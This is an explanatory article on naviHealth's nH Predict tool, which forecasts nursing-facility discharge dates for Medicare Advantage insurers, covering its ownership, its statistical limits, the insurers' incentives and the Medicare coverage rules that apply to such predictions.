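# Algorithmic discharge-date prediction in US post-acute care and the staff who must act on it

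## Background: who pays for a longer stay and who manages it

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members now get their benefits through private insurers' plans, known as Medicare Advantage. When one of these members moves from a hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation after a stroke or a broken hip, the insurer decides how long to keep paying. Several of the largest insurers have used software that predicts the day the patient will be ready to leave. The best-documented tool is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages this kind of care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

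Most of what outsiders know about the tool comes from two investigations. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal naviHealth documents and interviewed former employees. For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three largest insurers. UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. In BenefitsPRO (2025), a company spokesperson called it a guide for families and providers and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

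### Care after the hospital

Post-acute care means nursing, therapy or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Medicare spends more of its post-acute money on skilled nursing facilities than on any other setting. These are nursing homes, or parts of nursing homes, that provide short-term nursing and physical, occupational or speech therapy. Many nursing homes also house permanent residents, but Medicare does not cover their everyday help with eating, bathing and dressing. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intense therapy, often after a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Long-term acute care hospitals take the sickest patients, such as people being weaned off a ventilator. In home health care, nurses and therapists visit patients at home.

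Prices differ widely between these settings. The Senate staff put the average stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650, and 30 days of home health visits at about $1,907. A stay in a long-term acute care hospital averaged more than $47,000 in fiscal 2020. Insurers deny requests for the expensive settings most often. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, an analysis of federal data by the health policy research group KFF, gives June 2024 denial rates of 65 percent for long-term hospitals, 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 12 percent for skilled nursing. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) notes that the federal investigators who compiled these rates could not tell how many of the denials were wrong.

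### Fixed payments and daily rates

In traditional Medicare the government pays the facility directly, and any check on whether the care was necessary usually comes afterwards. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a set amount per member and pays for care out of that. It must cover everything traditional Medicare covers, apart from hospice, and it may add extras such as dental care or gym membership. In exchange, members accept tighter control. The insurer can require its approval before care begins (prior authorization), and it can later decide to stop paying for a stay already under way (coverage termination). By 2023, 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members were in plans that required prior authorization for at least some services.

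Medicare Advantage appears to cover about 35 million people. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*, a June 2026 newsletter post by a critic of the industry, reports that UnitedHealthcare has 9.3 million Medicare Advantage members this year, 26 percent of the total, and Humana has 7 million, or 20 percent. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), from an association of long-term care clinicians, counts 29.3 million members at 19 insurers, about 86 percent of enrollment, which implies a similar total of about 34 million.

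Insurers and facilities have opposing financial interests in how long a patient stays. Suppose a day in a skilled nursing facility costs $500, the figure for Medicare patients in *How Medicare can reduce waste in post-acute care*, a January 2022 brief by Ajin Lee for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. A 30-day stay then costs the insurer $15,000, and a 20-day stay costs $10,000. The government pays the insurer the same amount for that member either way, so a discharge on day 20 leaves the insurer $5,000 better off. The facility loses $5,000 in revenue but saves whatever ten more days of care would have cost it. In traditional Medicare, the facility has the same reason to prolong the stay, but no insurer keeps the savings from a shorter one.

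Real contracts complicate this but don't reverse it. Insurers negotiate their own rates, and MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that they paid skilled nursing facilities less than traditional Medicare did. Patients pay part of the cost of a long stay. An insurer that cuts a stay too short may also have to pay for a second hospital admission, which is a reason for caution. Insurers can save more by avoiding the facility altogether. Based on the Senate staff's averages, replacing a nursing-facility stay with a month of home health saves roughly $12,700.

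### Too much care, and too little

There is good evidence that Medicare has paid for facility care that patients did not need. Lee's brief cites an Institute of Medicine finding that post-acute care accounts for 73 percent of the geographic variation in Medicare spending, while patients in high-spending regions are no healthier. In a more telling study, Lee and fellow economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Susan Feng Lu compared more than 600,000 hospital discharges in New York and Florida between 2005 and 2015. Traditional Medicare pays for skilled nursing only after at least three consecutive days in hospital. It covers the first 20 days in full, then charges the patient a daily share through day 100 ($194.50 when Lee wrote). Among patients who left hospital before the third day, Medicare members and other patients went to nursing facilities at similar rates. From the third day, when the coverage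 starts, Medicare members were disproportionately likely to go to one.

The extra stays seem to have done harm. Some physicians send patients to facilities more readily than others, and the researchers used that variation to compare similar patients. Medicare patients with three-day hospital stays who went to a facility because of their physician's habits were more likely to return to the hospital within 30 days, mainly with infections. The effect was concentrated in areas whose facilities had empty beds and many citations for deficiencies. Lee puts the cost to Medicare at up to $345 million a year and suggests that the program adopt some of private insurers' practices, including active review of how long patients stay.

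The evidence of underuse comes chiefly from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. In a 2022 review summarized by the Senate staff, the inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. Thirteen percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, which would amount to 84,812 wrongful denials over a full year. Post-acute care was among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely. Insurers typically claimed that a cheaper setting would be enough when it did not meet the patient's clinical needs.

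Both findings are mostly about who gets into a facility. Lee and colleagues assumed the same length of stay everywhere, and the inspector general's post-acute cases involved refused transfers. A tool that predicts a discharge date is concerned with when a stay should end. Comparisons of the two programs are more relevant to that question. The Senate staff acknowledge studies, one of them on hip fractures, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and did as well or better, for instance by returning to hospital less often. Such studies tend to rely on data from 2018 or earlier. They make it likely that some stays can be shorter without harming the patient, but they don't show which ones.

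### naviHealth and its owners

Tom Scully ran the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, under President George W. Bush, and he had a large part in creating Medicare Advantage. He later became a partner at the private equity firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was then encouraging a shift from separate payments for each service to lump sums, and Scully knew that Medicare Advantage plans were losing money on post-acute care. Too many patients, he said on a podcast in 2020, spent 20 days in a nursing home because the rules allowed it: "It was just like Pavlov's bell." (He had by then made a fortune from the remedy.)

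naviHealth began as SeniorMetrix, a small analytics firm with an algorithm for post-acute care. Scully bought the firm for $6 million and renamed it. According to Ross and Herman, he raised another $25 million from friends and companies, including the rehabilitation hospital chain Select Medical, and a further $25 million from Welsh Carson. naviHealth offered to manage all of a member's care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and to share any savings with the insurer. Its main attraction was the algorithm, which compares each patient with similar past patients.

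naviHealth's *Health Plans*, an undated sales page, describes a stronger arrangement called "delegated, full-risk". "Delegated" means that the insurer hands over management of the care. "Full-risk" means that the contractor also takes on the cost, so it gains when spending falls below the agreed budget and loses when spending runs over. The incentive in the sum above then passes from the insurer to the company that runs the prediction. naviHealth also claims to cut post-acute medical expense by more than 20 percent and readmissions from facilities by more than 15 percent. If both figures are right, patients were getting cheaper care without a rise in readmissions, the usual sign of harm, but the company doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

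Investors liked the model. Ownership changed three times in five years:

| Year | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cardinal Health, a health care conglomerate | $410 million |
| 2018 | Clayton, Dubilier & Rice, a private equity firm | $1.3 billion |
| 2020 | UnitedHealth Group, through its Optum division | $2.5 billion |

Shortly before the last sale, Optum hired Patrick Conway, formerly Medicare's top clinician, to run the unit that would oversee naviHealth. After the sale, UnitedHealth owned both an insurer and the contractor that managed post-acute care for that insurer and some of its competitors. Federal rules cap the profit that a Medicare Advantage insurer may keep, but not the profit of care businesses under the same parent, so the group can also earn more by paying itself, according to Spencer Perlman, a health care analyst whom Ross and Herman interviewed. UnitedHealth declined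 to say how much naviHealth saves it, but Ross and Herman estimate several hundred million dollars a year. Scully still defends the idea behind naviHealth as a way to root out waste, but says he doesn't know what UnitedHealth has done with it.

Humana had signed up well before the UnitedHealth purchase, under an August 2017 contract that refers to the tool by an earlier name, LiveSafe. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, planned the move of its Medicare Advantage post-acute care to naviHealth in March 2021, according to an internal agenda in the Senate report. It was already using algorithmic predictions in August 2020, when an algorithm allotted 15 days to Dolores Millam, a member with a broken leg, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. Several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans and regional insurers, such as Security Health Plan in Wisconsin, were clients too. By 2023 naviHealth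 served plans with more than 15 million members, about half of Medicare Advantage.

UnitedHealth dropped the naviHealth name in January 2024, after STAT's *UnitedHealth discontinues a controversial brand amid scrutiny of algorithmic care denials* (2023) reported the decision in October. BenefitsPRO calls the business Optum Home & Community, and a current company page, UnitedHealth Group's *Optum Health*, lists a unit called Home and Community Care Delivery. Almost everyone outside the company still says naviHealth. The operation remains large. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA) summary of a June 2026 inspector general report, naviHealth processed half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at the insurers under review.

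The use of nH Predict is well documented up to 2023, and its continued use in 2026 is a less certain but reasonable guess. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, a June 2026 statement by LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, refers to algorithms "such as those being used by naviHealth". However, LeadingAge is a critic whose members have revenue at stake, and the federal figures it relies on count decisions regardless of the software used.

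### What other insurers bought or built

Ross and Herman report that Elevance, Cigna and Aetna's owner, CVS Health, have all bought predictive tools for managing care. The Senate documents give the most detail on CVS, which hired an outside vendor, Post-Acute Analytics. The vendor promised to monitor patients in real time, using artificial intelligence and a link to electronic medical records, so that CVS would spend less on skilled nursing. In April 2021 a CVS vice president told colleagues that she had about a week to find $19.5 million in savings for the next year's Medicare business. Post-Acute Analytics accounted for the largest share of the savings her group identified.

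CVS started in Ohio and Kentucky and had approved the program in 16 states by the end of 2022. Within months, it raised its forecast of three-year savings from $10–15 million to $77.3 million. CVS ended the program in 2023. The company also built its own model, which automatically approves some requests for skilled nursing, and began using it in May 2023. The model deals with admission and does not set a discharge date. CVS says that its automated tools cannot issue a final denial.

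### The people around a stay

The treating physician is responsible for the patient's medical care and gives the orders that other staff follow. Millam's doctor, for example, told her to keep her weight off the broken leg for at least six weeks, while the algorithm predicted a 15-day stay. Therapists and nurses at the facility see the patient most often, and their notes are the main record of progress. After UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying, a speech therapist wrote that Millam was not yet safe to live independently.

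The care coordinator, called a case manager in some sources, is the first person to handle a stay on the insurer's side. Coordinators work for naviHealth and are often trained as nurses or therapists. They collect the records, run nH Predict, talk to the family and the facility, and recommend either more days or an end to payment. naviHealth also set them targets for how closely their patients' stays should match the prediction. A medical director, who is a physician working for the insurer or its contractor, reviews the file and decides whether to deny payment.

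The patient and family may know little of this. Gloria Bent, whose husband was in a Connecticut facility after brain surgery in 2022, first heard of a discharge date when naviHealth called her. She knew nothing about the company, since the couple's policy was with UnitedHealthcare. A family can appeal when coverage is terminated, but if the patient stays in the meantime, the facility bills the family. Millam's bill had reached almost $40,000 by the time she went home.

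## Producing an expected discharge date from past patients

Care coordinators get the date by filling in a form. Ross and Herman describe a coordinator working in 2023 on the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator entered his main diagnosis and other conditions, then used drop-down menus to answer questions about how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes, nH Predict estimated a stay of 17 days. The coordinator, who had seen such estimates for several years, immediately doubted this one.

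### What goes into the estimate

Most of the questions are about function, meaning what a patient can physically and mentally do. The naviHealth white paper *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM* (Leibensberger, Terrell and Gaetano, 2019) explains how the company scores it. The questions come from an existing questionnaire, the Activity Measure for Post-Acute Care, and cover basic mobility, daily activities such as bathing and dressing, and applied cognition, which includes memory and communication. The full bank holds 269 questions, but a coordinator needs to answer only 20 to 25 of them because the test adapts to the patient. Its designers have estimated how difficult each task is, so the software can use each answer to help choose the next question. For example, there is little point in asking whether a patient who climbs stairs can sit up in bed.

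The tool also uses age, diagnosis, other illnesses and living situation, so two patients with the same fracture can get different dates. Coordinators can find much of this information in the records that a facility must send. naviHealth's *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2022) requires these to include therapists' evaluations of what the patient could do before the illness and can do now, where the patient usually lives and who can help there. A careless evaluation, or a careless reading of one, can change the date.

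### Which past patients count as similar

According to MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018), the database of past patients held 4 million records, collected since the mid-1990s. By 2023 it had grown to 6 million.

According to the white paper, naviHealth matched patients for its own analysis by function score at admission, a ranking of their other illnesses by severity, and one of 17 groups for the main reason for the stay. Age and living situation are not on the list. The live tool probably matches patients in a similar way, though the paper doesn't quite say so.

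The choice of comparison records may matter more than the matching. For the white paper, naviHealth drew them from what it calls a "Best Practice" dataset of patients from the facilities that did best on recovery of function and on efficiency, which here mostly means short stays. If the live tool uses the same records, its estimate approximates how long similar patients stayed in fast facilities with good results, not how long a patient would stay in an ordinary nursing home.

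Leibensberger and colleagues report that at one large health plan in the Northeast, the average stay fell from 18.7 days to 14.1 between 2014 and 2019, going from 29 percent above the target to 3 percent below it. These figures imply a target of about 14.5 days, so patients at first stayed roughly four days longer than the target. The target later looked accurate because stays had fallen to meet it. The researchers also report that readmissions fell slightly and that function at discharge held up, which they take as evidence that care became more efficient without getting worse. They warn that it would be a "gross misinterpretation" to treat 14.1 days as right for everyone.

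### What comes out

The result is a six-page report that covers the length of stay, a target discharge date, the expected gain in function, the hours of therapy per day, where the patient is likely to go next and how much help they will need there. naviHealth also lists the risk of readmission among its predictions. There is a simpler version with graphics for patients, and a company vice president told MedCity News that families found it empowering to talk through what recovery could look like.

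Some estimates include a decimal, such as the 16.6 days predicted for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. Averaging whole numbers can produce decimals, so the extra digit doesn't mean the estimate is precise. A range such as "probably between 10 and 26 days" would be more useful, but neither the company nor journalists mention one in their descriptions of the report.

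How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate that is five days out does little harm if a family uses it to decide when to have a wheelchair ramp built, but the error is serious if payment stops on the predicted day. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, and that they objected to how managers applied it. naviHealth's *Patients, Medicare coverage and data-supported tools* describes the tool as one input among many.

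### What the company has not published

naviHealth has not disclosed what kind of model nH Predict is. "Comparing a patient with similar patients" could describe a simple search for matching records, a regression formula or a more elaborate machine-learning system. Nor has it published the error of the estimates in days. When Ross and Herman asked for peer-reviewed studies that checked predicted discharge dates against what happened to patients, the company could not point to any. If it runs such tests internally, it keeps the results to itself.

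Little is known about the database either. A spokesperson said it includes other Medicare Advantage members, with details of their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to describe its sources or contents further. Outsiders can't tell how the records break down by age, race, sex or income. Experts in mathematical modeling told Ross and Herman that outsiders can't judge whether the predictions are valid without this information.

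In a 2023 lawsuit over the tool, the families of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members put its error rate at 90 percent. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that they base this widely repeated figure on the number of denials that reviewers later reversed. The figure reflects the outcomes of contested payment decisions, so it doesn't show how accurate the predicted dates are. If nobody appealed, the tool could miss by a week on every patient without a single reversal.

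The lawsuit may eventually produce better information. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued an order on the plaintiffs' demand for documents in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs are entitled to documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. However, documents handed over in a lawsuit do not automatically become public.

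### From many stays to one date

Predicting length of stay from past patients is a well-understood problem, whatever method naviHealth uses. A regression model estimates from past records how many days each patient characteristic tends to add or subtract, then adds these up for the new patient. A matching model finds the past patients who most resemble the new one and summarizes their lengths of stay. Both models usually produce a single number to represent a wide range of possible stays.

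Suppose a tool finds ten similar past patients, who stayed 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 28 days. Their mean stay was 17 days, the same estimate that the man with the broken shoulder received. Now suppose ten new patients need exactly those numbers of days, and the insurer stops paying for each of them on day 17. Six are finished by then, but the other four lose 2, 5, 9 and 11 days of care, or 27 days in total, even though the mean was correct for the group.

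The median, the value with half the patients on either side, would do no better. Here it is 16 days, and ending every stay on day 16 would cut five patients' stays short. The full distribution is more informative. Seven of the ten patients had left by day 19, and nine by day 26. Anyone who saw those figures would hesitate to say that a patient will be ready on day 17. The nursing home industry already reports stays in roughly this way. AHCA/NCAL's *Length of Stay Calculation*, a nursing home association's guide, gives the median along with the shares of patients who leave within 7, 14, 20 and 45 days.

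Statisticians often measure prediction error with the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual days, ignoring direction. For the ten patients and a prediction of 17, the gaps are 9, 7, 5, 4, 2, 0, 2, 5, 9 and 11 days, an average of 5.4. Calibration is a separate test of whether predictions are right for groups. A prediction of 17 days is calibrated if the patients who receive it stay an average of 17 days, as these ten do. A company could therefore truthfully say its predictions are accurate on average even though individual discharge dates are off by a mean of more than five days.

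When the average becomes a limit, the only patients who lose care are those who need more time than average, and they are usually sicker. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that "the people who are the neediest are going to suffer."

Deaths and returns to the hospital are a further difficulty because they are common and end stays early for reasons unrelated to recovery. In the Medicare records analyzed in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2019), 13.9 percent of patients admitted to a facility were back in a hospital within 30 days of leaving one. Adding two such patients to the ten, one who went back on day 3 and one on day 5, lowers the mean from 17 days to 14.8. The prediction gets shorter because some patients did badly. But leaving those records out removes many of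 the frailest people from the comparison. Better methods count such a patient as not having recovered by the day the stay ended. It is not known whether nH Predict does this.

### How well published models do

Researchers have found it hard to predict these stays from information about the patient. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Length of stay of post-acute care*, modeled 242,955 stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities in 2019 and 2020. The contributions in their results add up to a total fit of about 0.13 for stroke patients and about 0.06 for patients with hip fractures, heart conditions or joint replacements, where zero would mean the model does no better than giving everyone the same number. (A fit statistic for this type of model is not strictly a percentage of the variation in days, but these values are low.) They report that clinical factors explain roughly 90 percent or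 more of the variation, but that is a share of the small amount the model explains. The researchers had already removed deaths and stays shorter than 3 days or longer than 30, which should have made prediction easier. Their aim was to compare traditional Medicare with Medicare Advantage, so a model built purely for forecasting might do better.

An older study gives a clearer idea of the error in days. *Predicting the length of hospital stay of post-acute care patients in Taiwan* (Hung, Wu and colleagues, 2017) followed 178 patients with strokes and other injuries to the brain or spinal cord. Their stays averaged 24.3 days, with a standard deviation of 6.5 days. The model explained 14 percent of the variance, so the standard deviation of its errors was still about 6 days. Even this slightly overstates how well it could predict at admission, because one of its four predictors was the improvement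 in continence by discharge. Hung and colleagues note that some other models of stroke patients' stays did considerably better.

Neither study covers American skilled nursing facilities, and a company with six million records and detailed function scores may well predict length of stay more accurately than both. But its model would have to be much more accurate than theirs to bring the typical error down to two days. If stays varied as much as they did in Taiwan, it would need to explain about 90 percent of the variance.

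### Why past stays are a poor measure of need

Even a tool that predicted length of stay perfectly would not show how long patients need to stay. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman. People leave because a daughter can take them in, because their house has no stairs or because they have run out of money. A model trained on their records also learns the effects of these circumstances, without distinguishing them from the effects of recovery.

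The best evidence on this comes from the daily copayment that most patients in traditional Medicare start to pay after day 20. It was more than $150 during the years Werner and colleagues studied, 2012 to 2016. Among nearly 5.6 million admissions, day 20 was the most common day to leave, even though it has no medical significance.

The researchers then asked whether the shorter stays did harm. Because sicker patients stay longer, they needed differences in length of stay that came from the copayment rather than from patients' health. Medicare counts the 20 free days over a whole benefit period, which can include more than one stay, so a patient who used eight days earlier in the period reaches the copayment after only 12 days of the new stay. Among 291,134 such admissions, each day already used shortened the new stay by about 0.3 days. From that difference, the researchers estimated that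 each day lost raised the chance of readmission within 30 days of leaving the hospital by 1.5 percentage points. Each lost day saved Medicare $591 on the stay itself, but spending over the 90 days after the patient left the facility rose by $179.

These patients were sicker than average, and those who had used more free days differed somewhat in health from those who had used fewer. The result held when the researchers compared patients with similar numbers of illnesses, and when they looked only at stays at least 30 days apart. It suggests that some of the 20-day stays in Medicare's records were too short, but it applies to people who left because of the copayment, so not every patient would necessarily benefit from another day. A model cannot distinguish the stays that were too short from those of people who had recovered by day 20. Earlier work by the same team found that Black, Hispanic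 and poorer patients were more likely than others to leave on that day, so a model trained on such records could reproduce the disparity.

Payment rules had a similar effect in Taiwan, where patients pay a larger share after 30 days and the national insurer audits longer stays. Hung and colleagues partly blame these rules for their model's weak performance. They also found that stays were about 1.6 days shorter for every additional 20 years of age. They suggest that physicians may expect less progress from older patients, and that more of these patients develop infections and return to an acute ward. A model that uses age, as nH Predict does, could therefore predict an earlier discharge date for an older patient, even though neither explanation justifies giving that patient less time.

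Daily rates can also make past stays too long, and naviHealth's preference for efficient facilities is a sensible response. But selecting for short stays removes needlessly long stays from the records while keeping those that ended too soon. The company's other criterion, good recovery of function, gives some protection against this, but it is impossible to judge how much without the data.

Stays cut short by earlier denials are the most difficult case. If payment for the ten patients in the earlier example ends on day 17, the four longest stays shrink to 17 days and the mean falls to 14.3. If those records enter the database, the next ten patients with the same needs get an estimate of 14.3 days, and enforcing it cuts six of their stays short instead of four. naviHealth has said that its database includes Medicare Advantage members, but not whether it removes or corrects stays that an insurer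 ended.

### What an admission-day estimate misses

According to Ross and Herman, the company runs nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. Its policy is to wait until the facility's staff have evaluated the patient, but Gloria Bent said she got her husband's first discharge date before that evaluation. The date fell halfway through the eight weeks of rehabilitation his doctors had recommended.

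Even a careful assessment on the first day cannot account for what happens afterwards. Former coordinators described a legally blind 78-year-old man with a failing heart and kidneys who fell in the nursing home after the algorithm had predicted a 16-day stay. Infections, bad reactions to drugs and new strokes are also common in these facilities. The records of past patients include the extra days these events caused, but averaging spreads those days over everyone, so the prediction allows far fewer extra days than a patient who gets pneumonia needs.

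Updating the estimate during the stay should help, partly because patients with shorter stays leave first. In the example, four of the ten patients have gone home by day 14, and the other six stay for 21 days on average. For a patient still in the facility on day 14, the best estimate has therefore moved from day 17 to day 21, even if nobody has learned anything new about his health. If nobody revises the first-day estimate, it becomes increasingly too short for the patients who remain.

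New information about the patient can add to this. ePrognosis' *Deardorff Post-acute SNF Mortality and Home Discharge Index* has one model for the first day in a skilled nursing facility and another for day 7, which adds data from the facility's standard assessment. The index is only indirect support, because it predicts death and successful return home rather than length of stay, and it excludes Medicare Advantage members.

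naviHealth has a procedure for updating. Slides for facilities, naviHealth's *Partnering for Success in the Patient Driven Payment Model (PDPM)* (2020), call for a new function assessment at least every seven days, and the white paper states that staff adjust the expected stay as obstacles to discharge appear. The dates did move in some cases. Bent's family heard several. But a new function score only captures changes in function, and some of the reasons for a longer stay lie elsewhere. In a case that nursing home representatives described to the Senate, the algorithm predicted discharge after 13.2 days for a patient on intravenous medicine, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The prescription ran for another 16 days beyond that.

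## Deciding whether care is still covered

The patient with 16 more days of intravenous medicine had a strong claim to continued coverage, whatever the algorithm had predicted. Medicare bases coverage of a stay in a skilled nursing facility on the care a patient needs, and it sets no standard number of days for a broken hip or a stroke. The legal question for an insurer's reviewer is whether the patient still needs skilled care every day and whether a facility is the only practical place to get it.

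### The skilled-care test

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines the test in sections 409.31 to 409.35 of Title 42. The central wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Level of care requirement*. A service is skilled if a physician has ordered it and it is so complex that only nurses, therapists or similar professionals can safely provide or supervise it. Injections, most tube feeding, treatment of extensive bedsores and training to walk again after an injury count as skilled. Help with dressing, eating and using the toilet normally doesn't, and neither does handing out routine pills or watching a patient repeat exercises that a therapist has taught. A patient who is unable to manage at home can therefore still fail the test.

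The need must also be daily, which means seven days a week, or five for therapy if the facility doesn't offer it every day. Coverage continues if a physician suspends therapy for a day or two because the patient is exhausted. The care must be for a condition the hospital treated, or one that arose while the patient was recovering from it in the facility.

Finally, the facility must be the only practical place for the care. The reviewer has to consider the patient's condition and whether a cheaper alternative is available and feasible. An insurer could argue that a visiting nurse can treat the patient on intravenous medicine at home, but it would then have to check that a nurse is available and that the arrangement would work for this patient. For example, a facility stay is justified if traveling to daily treatment would be an excessive physical hardship, and may be justified if the patient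 could get there only by ambulance.

Care can count as skilled even when none of the individual tasks does, so reviewers have to consider the whole plan. The regulation gives the example of an elderly patient with diabetes and angina who is recovering from surgery on a broken hip. The patient needs skin care, pills, a diabetic diet, exercises and someone to watch for complications. A properly instructed layperson could do any of these things but would not understand how they affect one another, so managing the plan takes a nurse's skills and counts as skilled care. *Skilled Nursing Facility Level of Care* (2026), the criteria used by the Massachusetts insurer Fallon Health, includes this rule, quoting Medicare's manual on the need to consider the patient's "total condition" even when many or all of the individual services are unskilled.

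Medicare covers only the days on which a patient needs and receives this level of care. A patient can start or stop meeting these conditions from one week to the next, so a reviewer has to reassess coverage as the stay goes on.

### Coverage without improvement

Under section 409.32, the prospect of recovery does not decide whether care is covered, because a patient who isn't getting better may still need skilled care to keep the abilities he has or to slow a decline. That wording dates from 1994 or earlier, yet patients sued the government in *Jimmo v. Sebelius* over an "improvement standard", complaining that the contractors who process Medicare claims were still refusing payment once progress stopped. The federal district court in Vermont approved a settlement in January 2013, according to AAPC's *SNF Coverage Determinations*, and CMS agreed to revise its manuals to make clear that coverage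 depends on the need for skilled care.

In a manual for its staff, the Social Security Administration (2022) now says explicitly that a patient can qualify for coverage with "very little or no rehabilitation potential" and gives the example of someone dying of cancer who needs fluid drained and careful skin care. Some private insurers also cover care for patients who are not expected to improve. Commonwealth Care Alliance's *Skilled Nursing Facility SNF Services Under Medicare Part A* (2021) extends coverage to skilled nursing that maintains a patient's condition or slows its decline.

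Even after *Jimmo*, Medicare does not cover all long-term care. A patient with Parkinson's disease may need a therapist to work out which exercises will preserve his ability to walk, which is skilled care. Once the program is in place, an aide can usually lead the daily exercises, and Medicare doesn't count those sessions as skilled care.

The settlement affects how an insurer may use nH Predict, whose report includes the patient's expected gain in function. If a reviewer ends payment because a patient has stopped improving, without asking whether she needs skilled care to keep the function she has regained, he is applying the standard that the *Jimmo* plaintiffs challenged.

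### Why similar patients' stays don't answer the question

Suppose nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for two women with similar fractures. On day 17, one uses a walker and needs help only with bathing. The other is still learning to walk in daily physical therapy, and no therapist near her home can visit that often. Medicare covers day 18 for the second woman but not the first. A third patient with the same estimate might stop needing skilled care on day 9, and the prediction would not entitle him to another eight days.

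The legal test for coverage concerns what the individual patient needs now. A length-of-stay model is trained on when past patients left, so even more accurate predictions would not show whether a patient meets that test.

Past patients are still relevant. If most people with a certain fracture go home within three weeks, it is sensible to ask in the third week why this patient can't, but someone has to look at the patient's condition to find out. An insurer can also schedule such reviews without predicting an end date. Under Commonwealth Care Alliance's *Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Services* (2026), a clinician works with the facility's case manager every five days and checks the clinical documents against Medicare's test. The guideline doesn't prove that staff follow it, but it suggests that insurers can monitor a stay this way.

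### What a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider

Medicare Advantage insurers already had to match traditional Medicare's coverage, but the inspector general's review of 2019 denials found that they repeatedly applied their own criteria, as Ross and Herman reported. CMS responded in April 2023 with a final rule, CMS-4201-F, which applied to coverage from January 2024. The Federal Register (2023) contains the rule and the agency's replies to public comments. The rule's main provisions are in section 422.101, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*.

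That section requires insurers to follow Medicare's criteria for skilled nursing facilities, among others. An insurer may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established", and it must publish them with the evidence and its reasoning. If the extra criteria interpret a general Medicare provision, the insurer must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed or reduced care.

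An insurer could still argue that general terms such as "as a practical matter" need interpreting, but it has much less room to keep its criteria secret. In a comment to federal regulators that Ross and Herman quote, a hospital case manager in Texas complained that naviHealth would not approve skilled nursing for anyone who could walk 50 feet, even a patient who lived alone or had poor balance. Medicare's test includes no such distance. If naviHealth did apply that limit, an insurer that wanted to keep it after 2023 would have had to publish and justify it. An insurer that treated an nH Predict estimate as a coverage criterion would have to do the same, but naviHealth has published neither the model nor evidence of its accuracy.

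Insurers must also consider the patient's medical history (including functional status), the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Some commenters asked CMS to make the treating physician's judgment the primary factor in decisions to move patients between levels of care, at least where Medicare had no specific coverage policy, but the agency required only that insurers consider it.

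A separate provision, section 422.566, requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must hold a current, unrestricted license, according to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. The 2023 rule added that the reviewer's expertise must suit the service in question, so an insurer can no longer assign a decision about a stroke patient's therapy to a reviewer with no relevant background.

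Commenters told CMS that medical directors often made decisions without up-to-date information, and asked it to require that these doctors have direct access to the whole file and review it. CMS declined, saying that the insurer and its reviewing staff must consider the records but that a separate rule for medical directors was unnecessary. A medical director can therefore rely partly on what a colleague has read and summarized.

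Insurers mainly objected that the rule would prevent them from managing care. Tim Noel, who ran UnitedHealthcare's Medicare business, told CMS that restrictions on these tools would "substantially limit" what plans could do, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Another commenter pointed out that traditional Medicare's payment rules encourage facilities to prolong stays, which is a fair concern given the evidence of unnecessary facility care. CMS answered that insurers may still tell members about cheaper options and encourage them to choose one, but may not get them to do so by refusing care that meets Medicare's criteria.

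### How CMS treats a predicted length of stay

In the 2023 rule, CMS told insurers to base decisions on the individual's circumstances and not on "an algorithm or software that doesn't account for" them. It did not make clear how this applied to a tool such as nH Predict, which does use a patient's age, diagnosis and function. According to the Wisconsin Hospital Association (2024), hospitals warned CMS that some insurers had signaled they would not change their practices.

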